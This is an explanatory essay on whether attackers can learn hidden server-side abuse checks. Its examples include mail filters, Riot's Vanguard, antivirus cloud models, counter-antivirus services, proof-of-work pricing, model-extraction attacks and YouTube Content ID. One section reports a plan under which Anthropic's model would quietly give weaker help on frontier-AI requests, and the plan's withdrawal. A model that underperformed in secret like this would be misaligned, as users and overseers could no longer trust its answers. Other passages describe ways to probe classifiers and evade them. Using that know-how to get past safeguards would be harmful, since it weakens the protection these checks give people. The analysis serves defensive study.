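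In general, k accounts per wave divide the remaining range into k + 1 parts, so w waves can distinguish (k + 1)^w possibilities. The table assumes a new account for every test, priced at about $1.99, the figure mirageofpenguins gave for a replacement League of Legends account before Vanguard came to the game.

| Accounts per wave | Waves needed | Accounts in total | Cost at $1.99 each |
|---|---|---|---|
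| 1 | 10 | 10 | $19.90 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | $29.85 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | $53.73 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | $123.38 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | $1,988.01 |

If he reused the accounts that survived, he would need fewer: 7 for the ten-month search and 23 for the three-month one.

Delay therefore forces the attacker to choose between waiting and using more accounts. Saving seven months costs him about $34 at $1.99 an account, which is hardly a deterrent, but $1,700 at $100 an account. The effectiveness of delay thus depends heavily on the price of an account, and an operator who lets people open accounts freely gains little from it.

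The table applies to secrets that work like a limit, where each answer rules out everything on one side. Some secrets are easier to find. In the best case for the developer, a cheat has 1,000 separate parts and Riot detects exactly one. The developer can give each account a different mixture of parts, chosen so that each part would produce its own pattern of bans. Ten accounts allow 2^10 = 1,024 patterns, so a single wave could identify the part. The method fails if Riot detects several parts, or if it links the accounts through their shared computer and bans them all together.

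An operator can make delay more effective by varying its length. Suppose Riot banned each detected cheater after a random number of games from one to ten, and a developer thought there was an even chance that the new version of his cheat was detected. After five games without a ban, there would still be a one-in-three chance that Riot had detected it. He would learn of a detection as soon as he was banned, but he could be sure that the cheat had passed only after the tenth game. mirageofpenguins gave a similar reason for Vanguard sometimes detecting a cheat quietly and acting later, which is to make bans seem arbitrary to the developer.

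Delay also gives the operator time to change the check. If the mail service picked a new limit every two months, even the sender with nine accounts would find that his earlier answers no longer applied by the time he finished.

Riot's own delay is short by comparison. If each wave takes ten games and each game lasts half an hour, a search in ten waves takes 100 games, or roughly 50 hours of play. With nine accounts playing at once, the search takes about 15 hours. Real detections are probably harder to find than a single number, but these estimates are consistent with Chavez's modest claim that waiting slows developers down.

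### How much a false answer hides

An operator who must answer at once can sometimes answer falsely. Suppose the mail service replies immediately but reverses one answer in ten at random. A sender who runs the same ten-step search will get ten true answers only 35% of the time (0.9^10), and a single false answer leads him to the wrong limit.

He can overcome this by asking more questions. If a yes-or-no answer is false with probability p, it carries at most this much information:

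1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

When each answer has a 10% chance of being false, it gives the attacker about 0.53 bits of information, compared with one bit when answers are always true. The attacker therefore needs roughly twice as many queries.

| Share of answers reversed | Information per answer | Queries needed to find one value in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | about 19 |
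| 25% | 0.19 bits | about 53 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | about 340 |
| 50% | 0 bits | no number is enough |

These are theoretical minimums, and simple methods need more. If the sender asks each of his ten questions five times and takes the majority answer, he uses 50 queries and finds the right limit about 92% of the time. Even so, a 10% random error rate is a small obstacle, since better search methods have already saved attackers of image classifiers far more queries than a doubling would add.

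Honest users would suffer much more. Suppose a mail service handles a million messages, 10,000 of them spam, with a filter that makes no mistakes. If the service reversed one decision in ten, it would block 99,000 legitimate messages and deliver 1,000 pieces of spam. No mail service could do that to all its users, so an operator has to give false answers only to people it suspects.

Eidem and Jacobson (2018), in *Preventing reverse engineering of black-box classifiers*, proposed a defense against model copying for services that label customers' images or text. The service looks for signs of copying, such as an unusually large set of queries, an odd request or a customer's poor reputation. It keeps a running count for each customer, so that customers can't hide a large set by splitting it into small batches. For a small fraction of the suspicious queries, it replaces the correct label with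 a similar but wrong one. It could also give a vaguer label, such as "cat" or "animal" for a picture of a tiger, which is still true but less useful to a copier.

The service then stores the features of each such input with the false label. If the customer later sends the same input or a very similar one, the service returns the same false label. This defeats the majority method, because asking five times produces the same false answer five times. The rule has to cover similar inputs because an attacker could otherwise change one pixel and ask again.

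A service that reuses stored answers has to decide how similar two inputs must be to count as repeats. If only nearly identical inputs count, the attacker can get fresh answers by changing his inputs a little more. If less similar inputs also count, the service gives wrong answers to more inputs, some of which may matter to an honest customer who was suspected by mistake. False answers can also contradict true ones. If a mail service that limits batch size refuses 300 messages but accepts 501, the sender can tell that at least one answer was false. Contradictions are harder to spot in a classifier with thousands of features, because its inputs can't be ordered so simply, but an attacker who builds a surrogate model from many different inputs can still treat the false labels as noise and average over them.

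Eidem and Jacobson exempted several cases from false answers, including customers the service had vetted and uses where even a small inaccuracy would cause problems. They reported no experiments, so their proposal does not show how many false labels a service would need to stop someone from copying its model.

A labelling service can give an answer that is only slightly wrong, but an abuse detector has less room to mislead because its answer is usually yes or no. Blocking a harmless item hurts the sender, and delivering a bad one hurts the recipient. Facebook avoided both problems by only appearing to deliver the phishing message. (Apple's synthetic vouchers were also decoys, but they were meant to mislead Apple's own servers.) If every message appears to arrive, the sender learns nothing from his own screen however often he repeats the test, whereas random errors only slow him down.

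### When an AI service answers with a weaker model

Companies that run AI models face a similar choice, though they check each request with a classifier on the server and have no first stage on the user's device. They can refuse a flagged request or pass it to a less capable model. The less capable model gives honest users something useful while withholding the abilities the company wants to protect. If the company did not mention the switch, an attacker would have to guess from the quality of the answer whether the classifier had flagged the request.

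In most cases, Anthropic tells users when its classifiers flag a request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (9 June 2026) explained that when classifiers flagged a request to the new Fable 5 model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs" and expected it to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

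Anthropic treated a fourth category differently: requests for help with developing the most advanced language models. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to this the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), quoting the system card, the technical document released with the model. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling users. It could do so by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, or making small changes to its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

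Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic changed the policy within a day or so. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests in this category would also "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's fuller explanation. Anthropic had reasoned that a visible safeguard must be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It had also reasoned that it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. Anthropic now called this the wrong trade-off and said users should know which safeguards were in place and why.

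Anthropic's reasoning suggests that hiding a check can mean fewer harmless requests are blocked. If attackers can test where a check begins, the operator may have to make it much broader than the activity it wants to stop, which catches more legitimate users. Anthropic said it had deliberately made its visible safeguards cautious and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. A hidden check affects fewer legitimate users, but those it does affect may waste days on bad answers without knowing why. Willison was unwilling to accept that from a model he relied on.

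The hidden version did not last long enough to show whether attackers could have detected it. It might not have stayed hidden for long, since a user could have compared Fable 5's answers with another model's. It is also difficult to weaken a model without users noticing. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, although the company did not describe the released version that way.

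In its later documents, Anthropic promises that all switching between models will be visible. The help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that users see a notice and that each answer shows the name of the model that wrote it. If users turn automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the equivalent page for a newer model, describes all such switches as "transparent" and says that Anthropic blocks distillation attempts outright. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a refusal by default, along with the category of the reason.

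OpenAI seems to have moved in the same direction. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes OpenAI as planning to notify users of its coding agent, Codex, whom it was rerouting because of cybersecurity checks. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells Codex and API users when a request needs additional safety checks and offers them a faster but possibly less capable model.

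These notices give an attacker an immediate, truthful answer to each query, and he learns more from the category than he would from a yes or no. The notices don't identify the text that caused the switch, and a user may not know which text it was, because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages and files. But the company no longer relies on keeping the decision secret. It tries to make its classifiers hard to defeat even for people who can see the results. It also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, which it says is "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards".

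## The case for making queries costly and traceable

An operator who shows every result immediately can still make queries costly and record who sent them. The attacker then has to weigh each answer against its cost and the risk of being identified. Antivirus companies have good reason to take this approach because they can hardly hide or delay their results. Their software has to block a malicious file before it runs, and anyone testing the file can see that it was blocked.

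### Testing where Microsoft can watch

In their 2018 comparison of client and cloud models, Parikh and colleagues gave models on the user's computer one clear advantage, the ability to work without a connection. Cloud models put little load on the computer and prevent attackers from testing in private. In a fuller explanation the following year, Microsoft wrote that malware authors used to adjust a new program offline until antivirus products missed it before releasing it. With the decisive models in the cloud, authors had to release the program untested or test it where Microsoft could "observe them and react even before they begin".

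The record helps only if Microsoft can identify the attacker's test queries in it. Parikh and colleagues put the load on the cloud models at about 2.3 billion queries a day, so 1,000 test files sent in a day would make up roughly one query in 2.3 million. Attackers can also use the attack itself as the test, an option Microsoft left out. If the malware reports back from the computers it infects, its author learns how well it evaded detection, and the queries in Microsoft's record come from the victims' machines.

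Attackers can also put false entries in the record. According to the abstract of the same talk, *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Black Hat, 2018), attackers sent Microsoft fake telemetry (computers' reports about the files they encounter) to make malware look benign. The slides describe artificial traffic meant to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate. The attackers had guessed which features mattered most, including time, traffic and the certificate. Microsoft noticed because its models could not classify an unusually large share of the traffic from Windows 8 machines. It then added models that used other features and kept the fake reports out of its training data.

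### How many files to block before the author leaves

Two other Microsoft researchers, Sanghvi and Blackbird, wanted to use the record to find malware authors while they were still developing their programs. In *Starving malware authors through dynamic classification*, a 2018 Virus Bulletin conference talk, they expected better cloud protection to force malware authors to test against it. They planned to identify a sample of these authors' computers from telemetry patterns, device details and the suspicious files that came from them. A classifier would then learn what those computers had in common and look for new ones. Microsoft had applied for a patent on a similar idea in 2014. *Identifying suspected malware files and sites* (Brand and Michelson, 2019) described finding likely sources of malicious activity and flagging files that came from them.

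Once Microsoft has found an author's computer, it could block every file that comes from it. The author would probably notice and move to another machine, and Microsoft would have to find him again. Sanghvi and Blackbird therefore wanted to know how many files they could block without driving him away, and they called the result "starvation mode".

Suppose that when Microsoft blocks everything from the machine, each block has a 20% chance of making the author leave. If it blocks only one file in ten, failures look more ordinary and the chance per block falls to 2%. On average, Microsoft would block 5 files before he left in the first case and 50 in the second, but in the second it would let about 450 files past this classifier. The better policy depends on how many of those files Microsoft's other checks would catch and how long it would take to find the author again.

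The abstract mentions a test of how much protection the classifier adds but gives no figures. The abstract is evidence that Microsoft took the idea seriously enough to build a classifier, but it doesn't show that depriving attackers of feedback works.

A more recent case shows how much a single test can reveal. In *TA Phone Home*, Thomas, Cruz and Dinh (2025) describe an extortion attempt investigated by their company, Palo Alto Networks. The attackers had installed an old version of the company's security software on a virtual machine to test a tool for disabling it. The software was connected to the victim's security system, which gave the investigators some access to the attackers' machine. They found copies of the tool, videos demonstrating it, browsing history and an invoice. From these they identified a man and concluded with moderate confidence that he was one of the people selling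 the tool. They could not establish that he owned the machine or had carried out the attack. The attackers had made a mistake that others could avoid, so the case doesn't show how often attackers leave such traces.

### Paying to test in private

Malware authors have long paid to test their malware in secret. Counter-antivirus services check a file against many antivirus products and report which ones detect it. Legitimate scanning services do the same, but share uploaded files with antivirus companies. Scan4You, which opened in 2009, promised its customers anonymity and said it would not share their files, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. It had at least thousands of users. One tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from a retailer's stores. Another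 used it while developing Citadel, which infected more than 11 million computers.

Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* reports that Scan4You, too, advertised privacy as what set it apart. But some of its checks on web addresses went to Trend Micro's servers, so the antivirus company could follow them for years. Trend Micro was in contact with the FBI from 2014. This supports Microsoft's argument, because the vendor could see the part of the test that needed an answer from its server.

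Scan4You went offline in May 2017, after its two operators were arrested. Trend Micro expected customers to move to the largest remaining competitor, but saw no considerable growth in that service's web-address checks. Trend Micro concluded that most of Scan4You's customers had stopped using such services. That conclusion may be too optimistic, because some customers could have moved to services whose checks never reached Trend Micro.

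There was still demand for malware-testing services in 2025. On 27 May, American authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish police, seized four domains and their server. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* says that investigators made undercover purchases and confirmed that the services were designed for crime. One of the domains was AVCheck.net, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. Dutch police called it one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world. The other domains sold "crypting", which disguises malware so that antivirus products miss it. Criminals had used the sites for more than a decade, and crypting services cost from $15 to $1,000, depending on how many tests a customer wanted. Tech Monitor reported that, before the shutdown, police put a fake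 login page on AVCheck to warn users of the legal risk.

These cases are good evidence that attackers prefer not to be watched, although customers were also paying for the convenience of testing against many products at once. The cases also suggest that cloud models had not fully ended private testing. Customers still found AVCheck worth paying for seven years after Microsoft's comparison, presumably because they could still test against enough antivirus products without the makers finding out.

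### What a daily limit does

An antivirus company can monitor queries more easily than it can impose fees or delays on them, because many come from the people it is protecting. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a malware campaign that tried to attack more than a thousand computers in its first 30 minutes. A fee or a waiting period would have burdened the owners of those computers. Fees and delays work better for email, social networks and AI models, where the person who sends the item is also the one who might be abusing the service.

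The simplest charge is a limit on how many items each account can submit:

days needed = queries ÷ (daily limit × number of accounts)

With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, an attack that needs 100,000 queries takes 1,000 days on one account, or one day on 1,000 accounts. The attacker can still base new queries on earlier answers by pooling the answers from all the accounts. For comparison, Scan4You sold 100,000 scans a month for $30, or 0.03 cents each, though those scans did not query a single company's secret check.

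A daily limit also does little against an attack that needs few queries. The image attacks that need fewer than 1,000 queries would take at most ten days on a single account, and the ten-query search for a mail service's secret limit would finish on the first morning. Cutting the allowance to ten items a day would stretch the image attacks to as many as 100 days, but the ten-query search would still finish on the first day, and the lower allowance would also block honest people who send more than ten items a day.

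### Charging for accounts and devices

An operator can also apply the limit to each device. If the attacker runs his 1,000 accounts on ten phones, and the operator allows each phone 100 queries a day, the attack takes 100 days again. But families who share a tablet and pupils who share a school computer would have to share the allowance too.

The attacker may respond by running software that imitates many phones. Device attestation makes this harder because a security chip in the phone signs a statement that the phone is genuine and is running approved software. If the cheapest suitable phone costs $50, an attacker who wants to finish in one day needs $50,000 worth of phones, although he can reuse or sell them. Attestation can shut out honest people with old phones or unofficial operating systems, and it doesn't show whether the owner of a genuine phone is honest.

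Some operators could make new accounts wait before they get full access. A 30-day wait delays honest newcomers and an attacker's first set of accounts by a month, but the attacker can prepare later sets in advance. Software makers face a similar obstacle on Windows, where Microsoft warns users about unknown programs and invites submissions for analysis so that a program can start to build a reputation.

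Charging for accounts also burdens honest users. A $1 fee would cost the attacker $1,000 for his 1,000 accounts, but it would cost a million honest users $1 million in total. Payment records may help investigators, but honest users would also lose some anonymity. Attackers can also buy accounts that other people have already opened, so their actual cost depends on the resale price.

Suspending accounts after flagged queries affects attackers more than honest users, most of whom rarely submit anything that looks bad. But even rare errors add up. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless item in 10,000, errors are independent, and an honest user submits ten items a day. An operator that suspended accounts after one flag would suspend about 31% of such users within a year. Waiting for the third flag would reduce that to about 0.6%, but it would give an attacker three flagged answers per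 account instead of one.

### Puzzles priced by what an answer reveals

A flat charge is the same for every query, however much the answer reveals. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) tried to require more computation for the more revealing queries. Their system makes the user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read the answer, an approach Dwork and Naor proposed against junk mail in the early 1990s.

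The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer must find an ending that makes the string's hash start with a required number of zero bits. Trial and error is the only practical method. A puzzle that requires k zeros takes 2^k attempts on average, so 20 zeros take about a million attempts, and each extra zero doubles the work. The server computes just one hash to check the solution.

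To set the price, the operator trains many separate models, called teachers, on different parts of its data. They vote on each query. If nearly all agree, the answer reveals little about the data, but a close vote reveals more. The calculation adds random noise to the votes and estimates the chance that the noise would change the winner:

½ × the sum, over every losing class, of erfc((winner's votes − that class's votes) ÷ 2σ)

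Here σ is the amount of noise, and erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the lead grows. Two of the experiments used 250 teachers and a σ of 10. With only two classes, the chance would be about 0.02% for a vote of 150 to 100 and 24% for a vote of 130 to 120, so the second query would cost more.

The server keeps a running total for each user and compares it with the total expected from an honest user after the same number of queries. The work grows by 0.75% for each unit of difference, so it doubles about every 93 units. The table gives results for a classifier of small colour photographs that was itself 95.6% accurate.

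| Who is asking | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated honest user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
| Attacker with photographs like the training data | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
| Attacker with photographs of other things | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Attacker with only artificial images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

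The puzzles slowed the attacker who used unrelated photographs by a factor of about 170, and the honest user by about 23%. But they slowed the attacker who used realistic photographs by only about 24%, and that attacker built the best surrogate. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that realistic photographs may be hard to collect. This is less of a problem for a spammer, whose own messages are realistic examples of what a spam filter receives. Even the 24-hour delay is modest for an attacker who can leave a computer running overnight.

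The experiments tested attempts to copy a model, not attempts to get a particular item past it. An attacker closing in on the decision boundary might have to do more work, because the teachers are likely to disagree there, but these results can't confirm that.

Honest users spend extra time and electricity, and those with slow computers spend the most. Dziedzic and colleagues accepted up to doubling the time an honest user needs, and argued that this was better than giving people less accurate answers. Their running total also covers only one account, so an attacker can keep each total low by spreading queries over many accounts. They suggested setting the computation required for each query separately, so that using more accounts would not reduce it, but left building and testing that version to later work.

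## The case that a hidden classifier will be learned anyway

Fees, limits and puzzles work only if attackers run out of money or patience before they have enough answers to learn the classifier. Sceptics expect attackers to get those answers first. To protect anyone, a check must eventually block a message, close an account or set off an investigation, and anyone who can observe that outcome learns something about the check. The operator can make each outcome less informative, but attackers can keep adding to what they have learned and share it.

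### The fewest answers that could be enough

A simple count gives the minimum number of answers an attacker needs. Suppose he knows that the hidden check is one of N possible classifiers. After q yes-or-no answers, he has seen one of at most 2^q different sequences. If N is larger than 2^q, at least two of the classifiers would produce the same sequence, and he might be unable to tell which one he is facing. To be sure of identifying the check, he therefore needs:

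q ≥ log₂ N

The ten-query search for the mail service's limit met this minimum, since log₂ 1,000 is just under 10. A classifier with more than two classes can reveal more per query. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes.

The sceptics' case rests on how slowly the minimum number of answers grows with the number of possible checks. Identifying one check among a billion takes at least 30 answers, and one among a billion billion takes at least 60. If each answer carries less information, the number needed rises only in proportion. An outsider who got 0.08 of a bit from each account under Apple's photo-matching design would need at least 125 accounts to collect ten bits.

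However, an attacker may need far more answers than the minimum. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that flags every possible item except two. An attacker who has one of the two can find the other only by luck or by trying every candidate, because each refusal rules out only one. With 40 yes-or-no features, the minimum is 40 answers, but there are about a trillion candidates.

No mail service could use such a filter, because the service has to let ordinary mail through. More practical rules can be much easier to find. Suppose a filter flags any message that contains three particular words out of 1,000. There are about 166 million such rules, so an attacker needs at least 28 yes-or-no answers to be sure of identifying the right one. Lowd and Meek's method for rules of this kind starts from a flagged message, adds or removes one word at a time, and finds the rule in 1,000 queries.

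The bound also does not measure how hard it is to compute the secret from the answers. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, compare a neural network to a block cipher, a common type of encryption, with the network's weights in place of the secret key. A few blocks of text and their encrypted versions usually contain enough information to identify a 128-bit key, but nobody knows a practical way to compute a good cipher's key from them, because its designers made the output look random. A classifier has to treat similar items alike, so its output cannot look random, and an attacker can use that regularity to guide his search.

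### Learning enough to evade

Someone who only wants to evade a classifier does not need to identify it. Lowd and Meek express how much less useful a changed item is to him as a cost, which in the simplest version is:

cost = a₁|x₁ − b₁| + a₂|x₂ − b₂| + …

Here b₁, b₂ and so on are the features of the ideal item, x₁, x₂ and so on are those of the item the attacker sends, and each a is a weight for how much a one-unit change in that feature matters to him. A spammer would give a high weight to removing the product's name and a low one to changing most other words. The attacker starts with one item that the filter flags and one that it accepts, and looks for the accepted item with the smallest weighted difference from his ideal. Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable if he can do this with a polynomial number of queries, meaning roughly that the number grows no faster than some fixed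 power of the number of features.

Suppose a filter measures two features of a message, x and y, and flags the message if 2x + 5y is at least 10. The attacker knows the filter adds up weighted features, but does not know the weights. He starts with x and y at zero, which the filter accepts, and raises x until the filter flags the message, at x = 5. He then sets x back to zero and raises y until the message is flagged again, at y = 2. Five units of x therefore count as much as two units of y, so y has 2.5 times the weight of x.

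An attacker cannot tell whether the filter uses the numbers 2, 5 and 10 or 4, 10 and 20, but he doesn't need to, because both rules give the same answer for every message.

If the attacker knows that each feature's crossing lies between 0 and 10, he can locate it to within about 0.01 by halving the range ten times, using one query each time. A filter with 100 features would therefore take about 1,000 queries, and one with 1,000 features about 10,000. Adding features enormously increases the number of possible rules, but the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of features.

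He can also use the weights to choose which change to make. Suppose his ideal message has x = 4 and y = 1, for a total of 13. To get below 10, he can lower x by slightly more than 1.5 or lower y by slightly more than 0.6. If he loses the same value per unit by lowering either, he should change y. If he loses four times as much per unit by lowering y, he should change x. Lowd and Meek showed that when losses take this form, he can get as close as he likes to the accepted item with the smallest loss by changing just one feature, the one with the highest ratio of weight to loss per unit.

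This search does not work when a filter only registers whether each word is present, because the spammer cannot raise a word's value gradually. A word with a very small weight may change the decision only if the weights of the other words in the message add up to exactly the threshold. Finding out whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. The spammer can still get a message past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, as long as every change is equally undesirable to the spammer.

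They acknowledged that they had idealised the attacker's position by assuming that he knows which features the filter uses and can construct an item with any combination of them. A spammer can easily change his wording, but not the age of his account. A server-side check can use such information about the sender, which makes it harder for an attacker to search than the two-feature example suggests.

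Keeping a classifier secret makes it harder for attackers to find the easiest change that would get an item accepted, but it doesn't make that change harder to carry out. That difficulty depends on the classifier itself. An operator who expects attackers to find the change can instead try to make it more difficult, as Facebook did by relying on features that were hard to change.

### Copying a neural network from its labels

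Many classifiers are neural networks, which are not linear, but labels alone may still reveal enough to copy them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that companies selling access to models could not prevent copying just by withholding confidence scores, because customers could still copy some models from the labels. The models were small by today's standards.

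Cryptographers have since tried to recover the weights themselves. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, described the first attack that can in theory produce an equivalent network from labels alone. According to Carlini and colleagues, it worked only on networks with at most four hidden neurons, and its running time grew exponentially. Their own attack, published a month later, runs in polynomial time.

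Carlini and colleagues' attack recovers a network's weights from the shape of its decision boundary. In the networks they studied, each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. As long as no neuron switches between those two states, the network behaves like a linear classifier, so the boundary between two classes is flat and bends only where a neuron switches. An attacker who sees only labels can follow the boundary until it bends, and each bend reveals something about the weights of the neuron that switched. With enough bends, the attacker can work out the weights layer by layer.

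Carlini and colleagues reported extracting 935,370 parameters from a network that classified small colour photographs. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the experiment used internal information such as the network's gradients, so it was not a full attack from labels alone. It also left out the time needed to work out which bends belonged to the same neuron, which Carlini and colleagues had said could take weeks.

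Ito, Miura and Todo raised another objection in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). The polynomial-time claim assumed that every neuron is active about half the time, which they showed is unlikely in practice. They proposed a way around this problem, but called both their attack and the original "entirely theoretical" because both assume the attacker can locate the bends without numerical error.

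The attacks improved quickly in 2026. Chen, Tang and colleagues cut the time needed to group 2,000 bends by neuron from about 847 hours to about a minute. They also recovered the image-processing layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, in under 13 hours with about 2 billion queries. A month later, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reported the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, not the pictures of digits and clothes the networks were trained to classify.

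Ito and colleagues needed about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each one with six. The smaller networks have 13,546 parameters. If each parameter is a 32-bit number and each label gives 3.3 bits, the counting bound is at most about 130,000 answers. The attack used roughly 40,000 times as many, mostly to find and measure the bends, so a better attack may need far fewer.

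These attacks also rely on conditions that an abuser may not have. Ito and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how many layers and neurons the network has and can submit any numbers as input, and that the network calculates with high precision. A spammer has to submit actual messages and may not know what kind of model the server runs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) already addresses the first assumption. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) attacks a defence against extraction.

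Larger networks remain difficult to reconstruct. Biswas and colleagues tried to copy two networks that classified small colour photographs into ten classes. Even with privileged access to gradients, internal activations and the original parameters, their attack produced copies that agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of images. They also warned that high agreement does not prove an attacker has recovered the weights. For example, doubling a neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights changes the network's parameters but none of its answers. Recovering the exact weights matters much less to a spammer, who only needs to predict the answers, than to a company protecting its intellectual property.

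### Approximate copies of 11 antivirus products

An approximate copy takes far fewer queries than an exact one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, built copies of 11 antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and ESET, from yes-or-no answers. They collected about 241,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. For each malicious program, they used a halving search to find the few places in the file that determined the product's decision, which took an average of 66.53 queries and 1.91 seconds. They then trained a separate neural network for each product to predict its decision and the decisive places in a file.

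On test programs, the copies gave the same answer as the products 97.43% of the time and found 85.07% of the decisive places. The regions they marked made up only 0.05% of the files, though about a third of those regions contained none of the decisive places the researchers had found.

The 97.43% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the products classified an average of 91.46% of the test programs correctly. A perfect malware detector that knew nothing about any particular product would therefore have agreed with them that often on average. For Windows Defender, such a detector would have agreed 96.67% of the time, compared with 97.29% for the copy. A high agreement score can thus mean that the copy has learned to recognise malware, rather than how a particular product does it.

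The evasion tests are stronger evidence that the copies had learned something specific. When Yang and colleagues changed malicious programs in the places the copies had marked, an average of 83.78% got past the product. Two general methods that did not use those places succeeded 9.43% and 20.87% of the time. Yang and colleagues also got nine of the 11 products to flag altered versions of harmless programs, at an average rate of 81.33%.

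Whether these results apply to a hidden server check depends on whether the products were using their cloud services. Several details suggest they were not. Yang and colleagues tested only static detection, which examines a file without running it, and they say they used "offline or sandboxed" antivirus engines in isolated environments. Two of the products were offline command-line tools. The average query took about 0.03 seconds, which is easier to explain if the work happened on the same computer. However, the products ran with default settings, which might suggest that their cloud services were on. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that cloud analysis might still catch the altered programs.

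The study is therefore mainly evidence about the first stage. It shows how much someone can learn from yes-or-no answers without reading the program's code, and a server that answered as quickly and freely might reveal as much. It does not show that anyone has learned an antivirus company's cloud check this way.

### 82 uploads to YouTube

Older evidence comes from a check that did run on the operator's servers. In 2009 Scott Smitelli tested the audio side of Content ID, YouTube's system for recognising copyrighted material, and described the results in *Fun with YouTube's Audio Content ID System*. Coding Horror's *YouTube vs. Fair Use* quotes his reasons. He was angry and had "a lot of free time" after YouTube took down his parody of a car commercial because it used an unlicensed song. He could not easily re-edit the video, and YouTube identified it again every time he uploaded it.

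He uploaded altered versions of one song, "I Know What Boys Like" by The Waitresses, 82 times and noted which ones YouTube recognised. According to his conclusions, which EFF reproduced at length, YouTube usually found a match within minutes. It recognised the song even when the audio was almost inaudible or too distorted to listen to. It also recognised the song with constant background noise up to a level of 45%, and with changes in pitch or tempo of up to about 5%.

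YouTube missed an uploaded version of the song whose first 30 seconds were silent, but caught one that was silent after the first 30 seconds. He inferred that YouTube's database contained only data from the opening of the song.

He cautioned that he had tested only one song and did not know whether others had the same weakness. Some results made no sense to him. For example, YouTube recognised the song when he recorded it with a camcorder from 5 feet and from 31 feet, but not from 12 feet.

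Smitelli learned other things without uploading anything. In *YouTube vs. Fair Use*, a comment he wrote about a year and a half later, he said that a YouTube employee had told him which company supplied the audio matching. The company's patents were public, although they left out most of the important details. The employee also confirmed that flipping a video left to right had been enough to get past the picture matching. Sceptics expect secrets to get out in these ways too, because employees talk, suppliers publish patents, and people who have tested a system write about it, as Smitelli did, so that nobody else needed to repeat his 82 uploads.

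YouTube knew about the flipping and had decided to leave it alone. According to the employee, it was too much effort for most users, and "nobody wanted to watch a video that had been flipped". In Lowd and Meek's terms, even the lowest-cost item that the system accepted was not worth it to most people. Jeff Atwood, who writes Coding Horror, similarly thought the only way to defeat the system was to degrade a video so badly that it was effectively ruined. If he was right, YouTube had less need to keep its methods secret, though a silent opening got past the audio check with less damage to the video than his view allows.

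Findings about a hidden system can also be wrong or go out of date. In the same comment, Smitelli warned that his findings might no longer hold, and said YouTube was "so opaque about announcing changes" that research was difficult. Lifehacker quotes the cultural critic Mike Rugnetta, who remembered people opening disposable YouTube channels to test the system when it was much easier to fool. He thought many people who later believed they had beaten Content ID had uploaded something it was not set to detect. A successful upload can therefore mislead an attacker who does not first check that YouTube recognises the unaltered version, as it did with Smitelli's parody.

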